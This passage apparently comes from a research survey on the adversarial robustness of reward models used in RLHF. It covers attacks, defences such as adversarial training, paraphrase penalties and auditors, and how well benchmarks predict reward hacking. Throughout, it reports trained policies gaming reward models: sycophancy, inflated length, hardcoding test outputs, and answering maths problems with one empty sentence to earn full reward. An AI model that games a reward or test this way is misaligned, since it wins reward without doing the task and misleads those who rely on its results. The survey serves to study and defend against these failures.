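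Related models can also differ in other ways. RewardHackBench includes two small V2 models, one built on Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters and one on Llama with 3 billion. On one form of false authority, the Qwen-based model scored the sound answer higher in 34% of pairs and the Llama-based model in 85%. Counting all related models as one would therefore be too strict, and the 45% figure is an extreme case.

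Some related models are almost interchangeable. *JevAdvBench* compared two versions of a decision model, the later of which had just one more stage of training. On the inputs usable for both, the attacks flipped 45.7% of each version's correct decisions. Testing the later version showed that the extra training had not helped against the attacks, but it added almost no evidence that they work on other models.

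A new series of models isn't necessarily a new family either. Liu and Zeng's team started with the preference dataset of an earlier Skywork series when collecting data for Skywork-Reward-V2, then added data from more than 40 public sources. They kept many pairs without relabelling them when their best reward model confidently agreed with the label. Errors that this model shared with the original labels could therefore enter the new training data.

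Much of the evidence comes from Skywork models. They were both targets in the gibberish study, one of three in the Adv-RM experiments, three of eight in RewardHackBench and six of 26 in *Reward Auditor*. Agreement between these studies therefore supports a general claim less strongly than it would if each had tested unrelated models.

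## Does robustness gained in training extend to new attacks and data?

Retraining a reward model on examples of its mistakes often makes it resist the attack that produced those examples. This defence is more valuable if the model also resists attacks not used in training and stays robust on data from other sources. In tests, robustness often extends to new fixed perturbations, but much less to new searches for errors.

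### Adding adversarial pairs to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues turned the output of their Adv-RM attack into training pairs without human labelling. Each pair has a response from the attack as the rejected response and an ordinary response to the same prompt as the chosen one. They kept an attack response only if the target model scored it above the average ordinary response and a second reward model gave it an unusually different score. The chosen response also needed an above-average score, so that a poor answer would not be treated as a good one.

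They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the successful attacks to the data and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped. The final model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, so the adversarial training did not make it worse on ordinary pairs.

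This result doesn't show that the retrained model would resist a different attack. Adv-RM misses responses that both of its reward models overrate. If both favour long answers, for example, those answers never enter the training data, and the retrained model can keep that weakness. A stronger search might also succeed. Bukharin and colleagues kept training until the attack failed, so its failure isn't an independent test of robustness.

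The training examples also seem to have been narrow. When Bukharin and colleagues added many more than 1,000 pairs, policies trained with the resulting reward model got worse. They suspect the pairs were too similar to one another and caused overfitting.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a partial outside test in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained policies with several kinds of reward model and measured sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), excessive response length, and code gaming (passing visible tests by cheating, such as hardcoding the expected outputs). The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The drift penalty is a standard safeguard that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

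| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Ordinary, with drift penalty | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 47.6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 198 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 36.4 |

Adv-RM prevented 72% of the increase in length, 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in code gaming. So its benefits extend partly beyond the attack used in its training. However, Beigi and colleagues tested it as a rival to their own method, and they used ordinary policy training, which is a different challenge from a search designed to find errors.

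Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, also adds adversarial pairs but finds them one token at a time. To produce a good response with a low score, it takes likely next tokens from a language model trained on the preference data and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. To produce a bad response with a high score, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. They kept the responses that reversed a ranking, paired them with the original responses and retrained the reward model.

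On perturbations not used in training (added length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings), reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy on average than those trained ordinarily. This held for models based on both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Results for capital letters were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these losses could be due to chance.

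Pathmanathan and Huang used new perturbations, but they trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset, first HH-RLHF and then BeaverTails. Their results show that REFORM works when a developer reruns it on a second dataset. They did not test whether a model that REFORM has made robust on HH-RLHF is also robust on BeaverTails without retraining.

Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM makes reward models robust in general, and they mention paraphrases in different styles as a possible gap. They also warn that finding every failure by generating text may be infeasible, and suggest that guarantees would require methods that work on a model's internal representations.

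### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Let s be the annotators' score for response y, and let ỹ be a paraphrase of y. The loss for one example is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps the model's score close to the annotators' score. The second penalises any difference between the model's scores for the two versions, and α, which Wu and colleagues set to 10, is its weight. Suppose the annotators' score is 3, and the model gives the original 2.8 and the paraphrase 2.3. The first term is 0.04 and the second, after weighting, is 2.5, so training mainly pulls the model's two scores together.

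They trained this regularised model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on reWordBench, so both the data and most of the perturbations were new to it. The paraphrases were more familiar, because Llama 3 70B wrote them for both training and testing. Each cell in the table gives the result for the standard model, then the regularised one. Accuracy is in per cent and drops are in points.

| Category | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered text | Average drop | Drop under paraphrase |
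|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | 15.3 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 57.7 | 16.6 / 8.7 | 6.6 / 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 73.1 | 9.2 / 5.8 | 11.8 / 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 69.1 | 20.7 / 15.8 | 4.9 / 5.5 |

The average drop shrank in every category, including Reasoning, even though HelpSteer2 has no dedicated code or mathematics data. This is good evidence that training on one perturbation can protect a model against others. A simpler method, which adds the paraphrases to the training data with the same scores, also reduced every average drop, but by less.

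Part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original text. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points because the regularised model gained 4.3 points on altered text and lost 3.1 on the originals. It would make fewer mistakes overall than the standard model only if more than about 42% of the inputs were altered. This threshold is about 35% for Reasoning and 54% for Chat Hard. On Safety, the standard model is more accurate on both kinds of text.

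Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered text is the better measure of a model's quality, because a model may score well on the original benchmark by overfitting. If they are right, the losses on the original text matter less than these percentages suggest.

Surprisingly, the drop under paraphrase barely changed on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning, while the drops under all the other changes fell by about 8 points on Chat Hard and 5 on Reasoning. The model therefore did not simply learn to ignore paraphrasing. The penalty may have made its scores less sensitive to wording in general, which would also explain the lower accuracy on original pairs where a small difference in wording matters. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

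### Separating quality from superficial features

Making scores less sensitive to every change can hide real differences in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method developed at Google DeepMind that tries to avoid this. It trains the reward model on causal pairs to teach it which differences matter and on neutral pairs to teach it which ones to ignore.

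Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, first lists the features that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these features better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response in a causal pair. To make a neutral pair, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to it, so they label the pair a tie, and the reward model should not prefer one answer for being longer or better formatted. Finally, they keep mainly the new pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model.

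Causal pairs use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a neutral pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

tie loss = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. A difference of 1.5 in either direction raises it to about 0.95.

Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench and reWordBench. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so the CROME team rebuilt it from the paper and correspondence with them. CROME did better than the alternatives under 21 of the 23 changes in the rebuilt version, although its training included none of these changes.

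The main alternative was RRM, an earlier method that adds training comparisons with responses taken from other prompts. CROME's accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered text than on RewardBench, in relative terms, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. The next table shows where CROME's advantage comes from. It covers a second experiment, in which the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the new pairs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

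| Training method | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61 | 59.97 | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53 | 64.68 | 17.85 |
| CROME | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

CROME beat RRM by 3.2 points on the altered text, but it was already 2.6 points ahead on the originals, so most of its lead comes from higher accuracy overall. Altering the text lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both methods, about 3 points less than for ordinary training.

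Srivastava and colleagues also tried CROME with different base models. Its average score on RewardBench was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model. It was better on Safety in all six but worse on Chat Hard in three. This shows that the gain in ordinary accuracy extends across base models, but not that robustness to altered text does too.

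The neutral pairs that worked best on RewardBench used unrelated questions, but those that worked best on reWordBench used a rejected answer rewritten to match the content of the chosen one. A developer who compared these versions only on RewardBench would not have picked the one that did best on reWordBench's altered text.

### Training against one attack and testing against another

The defences above were tested mainly on fixed perturbations or on their own attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo, compares how several training methods perform against several optimised attacks. It covers reward models and two kinds of model that score texts for search engines.

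Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it scores higher than the chosen one. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. HotFlip chooses replacement tokens using the reward model's gradients, which show how a small change would affect the score. Contextual swaps use a separate language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

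The researchers trained separate models on simple edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, with a penalty whenever the altered text scored higher than the original. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the loss, and tried a paraphrase penalty like that of Wu and colleagues. Combined training used everything except paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

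| Training method | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Contextual swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

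Every method lowered the success rate of every attack, so some robustness extends to new attacks, but it is often much weaker against them. Training on simple edits cut their success rate by 26 points but HotFlip's by only 7. Combined training gave the best or joint-best result against the three attacks it included.

Contextual swaps are the most informative test because none of the methods trained on them. They succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model. Combined training raised the average number of editing steps from 49 to 83. This would slow an attacker with a limited number of attempts, but it did not stop a search that could try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

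The Waterloo researchers conclude that current adversarial training often fails to generalise across attacks. Their clearest evidence comes from a model that reorders search results. After that model was trained on inserted sentences, the HotFlip attack succeeded against it 100% of the time, up from 97.9%, and needed fewer steps. For reward models, the table supports the milder conclusion that the protection extends to other attacks but is often small.

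The paraphrase penalty barely helped here, although it roughly halved the average drop on Chat and Chat Hard in Wu and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that a search, unlike a fixed change, can continue until it finds words that the model still scores too highly. The studies also used different training data, base models and paraphrases, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference.

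The researchers also tested on new data. They trained on HelpSteer3 and Skywork's preference data, then tested on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, choosing prompts on which all their models had ranked every response correctly before the attack. The results therefore apply to pairs that are fairly easy for these models, and rankings on harder pairs might flip after fewer edits.

### Detecting the same behaviour in another domain

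Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), by Beigi and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a separate classifier, the auditor. A language model, the hacker, learns to write responses that score highly and avoid detection by the auditor. The auditor learns to tell these responses from good ones using the reward model's internal representations. When developers later train a policy, they multiply each reward by a number between 0 and 1, based on how genuine the auditor rates the response.

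Beigi and colleagues tested whether detection extends to new domains by training the auditor on one of three domains (sycophancy, length or code gaming) and testing it on the other two. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the auditor rates a random genuine response as more genuine than a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5, and auditors tested on their training domain averaged 0.82. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

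The next table shows how policies behaved when the auditor came from the same domain or a different one. Lower numbers are better.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

An auditor trained on sycophancy or length also reduced code gaming, but by no more than the ordinary drift penalty did. For Llama-2-7B, whose results without an auditor nearly match the first row, the drift penalty alone gave 57.6% sycophancy, 271 tokens and 47.9% code gaming. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length reduced the other by much more than the drift penalty did, so it seems to have learned something the two behaviours share.

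Reward hacking spread between domains more readily than detection did. A policy trained only on code gaming also became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained on code may therefore miss other undesirable behaviours that a policy learns from code gaming.

These AUC figures measure the auditor's performance. The reward model itself still gives the exploits high scores, so anyone who uses it without the auditor remains exposed. The auditor also needs access to the reward model's internal representations, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

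### Which extensions have evidence behind them?

The table compares the tests by what was new in each.

| Defence | Trained against | Tested against | Source of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Its own attack | The same attack; three bad habits in trained policies | Same for its own attack; new for the bad habits |
| REFORM | Responses from its own search | Four fixed perturbations | Same |
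| Paraphrase penalty | Paraphrased responses | 28 fixed perturbations | New |
| CROME | Changes in quality; irrelevant differences | 23 fixed perturbations | New |
| Combined training | Simple edits, HotFlip, PGD, inserted sentences | Three of these attacks and contextual swaps | New |
| ARA | A hacker in one domain | Exploits in the other domains | New |

The best-supported finding is that robustness gained from one kind of training example extends to new fixed perturbations. This happened with REFORM, the paraphrase penalty and CROME, which used different training data and base models. However, the paraphrase penalty and CROME were both tested on versions of RewardBench, so together they provide evidence from only one new benchmark.

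There is weaker evidence that robustness extends to new optimised attacks. Combined training slowed contextual-swap attacks but barely reduced their success, and Adv-RM's tests did not include attacks that used a different search method. Claims that a defence stops attacks in general are therefore based mostly on assumption.

Good results on a new dataset also don't show how much robustness was lost in the transfer. Suppose a defence reduces the drop in accuracy under attack by 7 points on RewardBench. About half of the benefit has been lost if the defence reduces the drop by 15 points on held-out pairs from its own training dataset, but none has been lost if the reduction there is also 7 points. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by running the same attack on both datasets, with and without the defence.

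These experiments also don't show whether training for robustness would protect the largest reward models. The Adv-RM attack succeeded on models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, but Bukharin and colleagues tested the defence on models with 8 billion. The reward models in the REFORM, CROME and Waterloo experiments had at most 14 billion.

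## Do tests on fixed datasets predict reward hacking?

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers, but a much poorer guide to what happens when a policy trains against it, because the policy produces its own data. At each step, the reward model scores the policy's responses and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the next batch comes from a slightly different distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this distribution shift as a central concern in RLHF.

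### How a policy moves away from the test data

The training algorithm usually maximises a KL-regularised objective, which subtracts the drift penalty mentioned earlier from the reward:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The average covers the training prompts x and the responses y that the policy writes. π(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the logarithm is 4.6, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.23 points.

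The policy that maximises this objective writes each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). With β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative frequency by e^20, or about 485 million. A response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000 responses from that model. But if it scored one point above all the others, the optimal policy would write it more than 99% of the time. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

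The KL penalty measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but a policy can get worse without moving far. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward of a policy trained on legal questions rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence was still below 0.01.

As a policy is optimised against a reward model, the reward usually keeps rising, while true quality improves for a time and then often declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation. A test on a fixed dataset can miss the cause of the decline. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If apologies are rare in the test set, this error hardly affects the reward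 model's measured accuracy, but a policy can still learn to apologise in every answer.

### Reward models that passed a rewording test

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari et al., ICML 2026) combines fixed tests, an optimised attack and policy training. For the fixed tests, GPT-4o made eight kinds of change to problems and solutions from ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark in which people have marked the errors. The table shows the average change in score for two process reward models, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

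| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four changes keep the reasoning intact, and the scores barely moved. A developer who had run only these tests would have concluded that both models were robust. The other changes break the link between question and solution or corrupt the argument, so scores should fall sharply. Skywork-7B's scores fell only slightly for solutions with false assumptions. The Qwen model's scores fell far more on average, but many of the corrupted solutions kept their high scores.

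Tiwari and colleagues' results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. Their plots show a large fall for Skywork-7B and little change for the Qwen model, but their averages show the Qwen model losing more. Skywork's typical fall of 0.8 is also hard to reconcile with its average of 0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25. The plots and the averages both imply that at least one model often gave high scores to solutions of the wrong problem, but it isn't clear which model did so more.

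Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the score from a process reward model as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of problems solved never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contained no mathematics that could be marked wrong.

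The same Qwen model had resisted the search for adversarial strings, probably because the flawed steps remained and lowered the score. The policy, however, could omit the solution altogether.

The reward for the Skywork policy's elaborate but wrong solutions also depended partly on style. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the original policy's average reward was 0.246 and the trained policy's was 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics reduced the average to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. This drop of 0.17 compares with 0.02 when the benchmark solutions were reworded. The most likely reason is that the policy learned to use phrases that the reward model overrates and that are rare in the benchmark. However, the benchmark test used Skywork-7B and the training run used the smaller Skywork-1.5B, so part of the difference may come from the model.

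The low accuracy may not be due to reward hacking. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so the policy might have solved few of them even when trained with a correct reward, and there was no comparison run to check this. Wrong and empty solutions earned nearly perfect scores, which is stronger evidence of reward hacking, but it comes from one small policy and two reward models.

### Choosing among answers and training a policy

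Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on RewardBench 2 predict a reward model's usefulness in two applications. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

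In the second application, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same Tulu model against each of 17 reward models. They set β = 0.05 and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before this training, the model scored 54.1. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
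|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on another model or trained on other prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But training with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2.

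The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72 across all 17 runs. It falls to 0.21 without one deliberately bad reward model. The benchmark can therefore identify a very poor reward model, but it can't rank the good ones for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last group to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. They advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the top model itself. They tested only five mismatched reward models, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it persisted when they reran those models with a weaker KL penalty.

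These results are also weak evidence about reward hacking. Malik and colleagues reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would get the same score as one that improved and kept its gains.

A reward model with perfect accuracy can still be of little use for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly under a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and much faster under one that ranks most pairs wrongly. Suppose an accurate model gives scores of 1.000, 1.001 and 1.002 to the three answers a policy usually writes. The order is right, but the differences are too small to change the policy much. A second model might rank the two worse answers in the wrong order but score the best one 5 points higher, which would quickly make that answer more common.

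### Two other attempts at prediction

An earlier benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, was the first attempt to test such predictions with votes from real users. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had nine leading reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They built a preference dataset from each reward model's scores and trained a separate copy of Llama on each dataset. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes between the trained copies without knowing which was which.

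The ranking on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the users' ranking. Four of the nine reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, produced chatbots that scored slightly below the unmodified Llama model, but within the margin of error. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, where accuracy on human votes was the best predictor.

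With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation is probably also an overestimate, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures with the same nine outcomes, and the benchmark's votes and the outcomes both came from Chatbot Arena. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs, so the reward models scored only responses from the starting model, not those the policy wrote later. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO.

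*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MRMBench, which tests what information a reward model represents internally, not how accurately it ranks responses. Huo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier to predict human ratings of six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness, from the model's internal representation of each response. If the classifier predicts a quality well, the representation contains information about that quality, but the reward model may not use this information in its scores.

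To test MRMBench, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train the same Llama policy with PPO. The correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. This looks much better than the RewardBench 2 result, but the test was easier because the ten reward models used two closely related base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs from one data pool. More data probably improves both a reward model's benchmark score and the policy trained with it. The experiment doesn't show whether MRMBench can compare reward models trained on data from different sources or built on unrelated base models.

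Huo and colleagues also used their fixed data to monitor a training run. When the reward model's representation of a response was far from all the groups of examples in the benchmark, they left that response out of the PPO update. The policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. This suggests that fixed data can help detect when a policy has started to produce responses unlike the benchmark examples, even if accuracy on those data doesn't predict how the policy will change.

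### What each kind of test is good for

Fixed tests take far less compute than training runs. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs. If the benchmark uses one GPU, a PPO run takes almost 6,000 times as much GPU time. Other researchers can also repeat a fixed test exactly and see which inputs caused the errors. When a training run reveals a new exploit, they can turn it into a fixed test. For example, they could quickly check whether another process reward model has the Qwen model's weakness by having it score an opening sentence with no solution.

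The earlier results for policies trained with Adv-RM's reward model suggest that repairing errors found by an attack can also make reward hacking less severe. A fixed test can therefore be worth running even if its overall score predicts reward hacking poorly.

Training runs have the advantage of testing a reward model on the responses it will have to judge in use. But each run tests only one combination of reward model, policy, prompts and settings. The reward models that failed to improve the Tulu policy might have worked well with a policy from their own model family.

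A training run may also show no hacking because it was too short. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against language model judges with particular biases. In two settings, the policy did not exploit the bias. The researchers suspect the behaviour the judge favoured was rare in those domains, and that the policy might have found it with many more training steps. In the other settings, hacking began at very different points in training.

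Training runs are thus better at showing that a reward model can fail than at showing that it is safe. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

### Would more datasets improve prediction?

Adding similar benchmarks would probably do very little to help predict reward hacking. Malik and colleagues scored their 17 reward models on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench, and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Correlations between the five sets of scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, though the three deliberately bad models make the agreement look stronger than it would be among good ones.

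More importantly, the benchmarks were wrong in the same way. Three reward models built on Llama Instruct took the top three places on four of the five benchmarks and were among the leaders on the fifth. After PPO, the policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 56.4, below every policy trained with a well-matched reward model. Averaging the five benchmarks would still have ranked these three models first. The benchmarks didn't measure how well each reward model suited the policy, and adding more general benchmarks could not have provided that information.

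New data may be more useful if they reveal a weakness that existing data do not. Frick and colleagues divided their human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the users' ranking better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, however good the reward model is elsewhere. The difference is too small to be reliable with nine models, and the categories all came from one dataset. The result is still a reason to report the worst score across datasets as well as the average, since a serious weakness on one of ten datasets would hardly change the average.

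*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. The strength of the correlation depended on which prompts and responses were in the test set. With a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt improved prediction more than adding prompts did.

These studies all compare ordinary accuracy with policy performance, and don't test whether a reward model that stays accurate under perturbation on several datasets is also harder for a policy to hack. Tiwari and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it is, because their reward models barely reacted to rewording and policies still learned to exploit them.

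## Which datasets would add information, and how is diversity measured?

A new dataset adds information about an adversarial finding if the finding could plausibly come out differently on it. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, this is probably most likely on data unlike their training data. Liu and colleagues, who developed the models, report that information seeking and coding make up 73% of the 40 million pairs they collected, while role play makes up only 0.4%. Over 95% of the pairs are in English, and over 99% contain text written by language models. A dataset of role play, or of conversations in other languages, would therefore be a more informative test than another English dataset of coding questions, which would closely resemble this collection.

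### Seven ways datasets can differ

Most benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers the more helpful or correct response, but other tasks can give different results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) converts tests of safety, moral judgement and social bias into pairs of responses. Across 24 reward models, the original RewardBench score correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on the tests that have right answers, and at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. The 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is about −0.67 to 0.04, so a high RewardBench score is no evidence that a model avoids these stereotypes. Two tests of gender bias also gave conflicting results. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely, the one with the least bias on one test showed the strongest stereotypes on the other.

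*M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and reports a significant gap in reward model performance between English and the other languages. Reward models also did better where the translations were better, so part of the gap may come from flawed translations in the test data.

Datasets can test long responses, long documents supplied with a question, or long conversations. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests long responses and finds that performance is related to the position of an error and the length of the response. *LongRM* (2025) adds long documents to its questions and reports accuracy for each range of lengths. *PRMB* (2026) uses long counselling conversations. Reward models' scores on PRMB had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the responses they picked from several candidates, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values match a comparison of nine reward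 models, so this difference is too small to show that PRMB predicts that quality better.

Which language model wrote the responses matters if a reward model favours one model's style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how predictable each response is to one language model compared with several others, then checks whether the reward model gives higher scores to the more predictable responses. This method needs no new human labels.

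Annotators' instructions and tools affect the labels. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs and trained a reward model on each set. The average score across benchmarks was 71.4 when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 74.2 when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and language models.

A dataset can be difficult because its prompts are hard or because its responses are hard to compare. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of the prompts in their five datasets, and most were rated medium or hard. But even when a prompt is hard, the comparison is easy if one response is obviously wrong. RM-Bench makes the comparison harder by varying style. The two responses have a similar style at its normal level, while the worse response has the better style at its hard level. Liu and colleagues report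 that the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell from 71.9% at the normal level to 42.1% at the hard level, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Datasets also differ in whose preferences they represent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on personalised preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their results in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their results after PPO. Personalised versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. These coefficients are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish correlations this small from zero.

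The next table gives an example of each difference. The last column describes a result that would show that an earlier finding is local, meaning it holds only for some kinds of data.

| Difference | Available data | Weakness it could expose | Result that would show a finding to be local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The social tests of Ghazaryan and Dönmez | Stereotypes that general benchmarks miss | Paraphrasing flips many rankings on chat but few on moral judgement |
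| Language | *M-RewardBench* | Poor judgement outside English | A defence trained on English paraphrases helps only in English |
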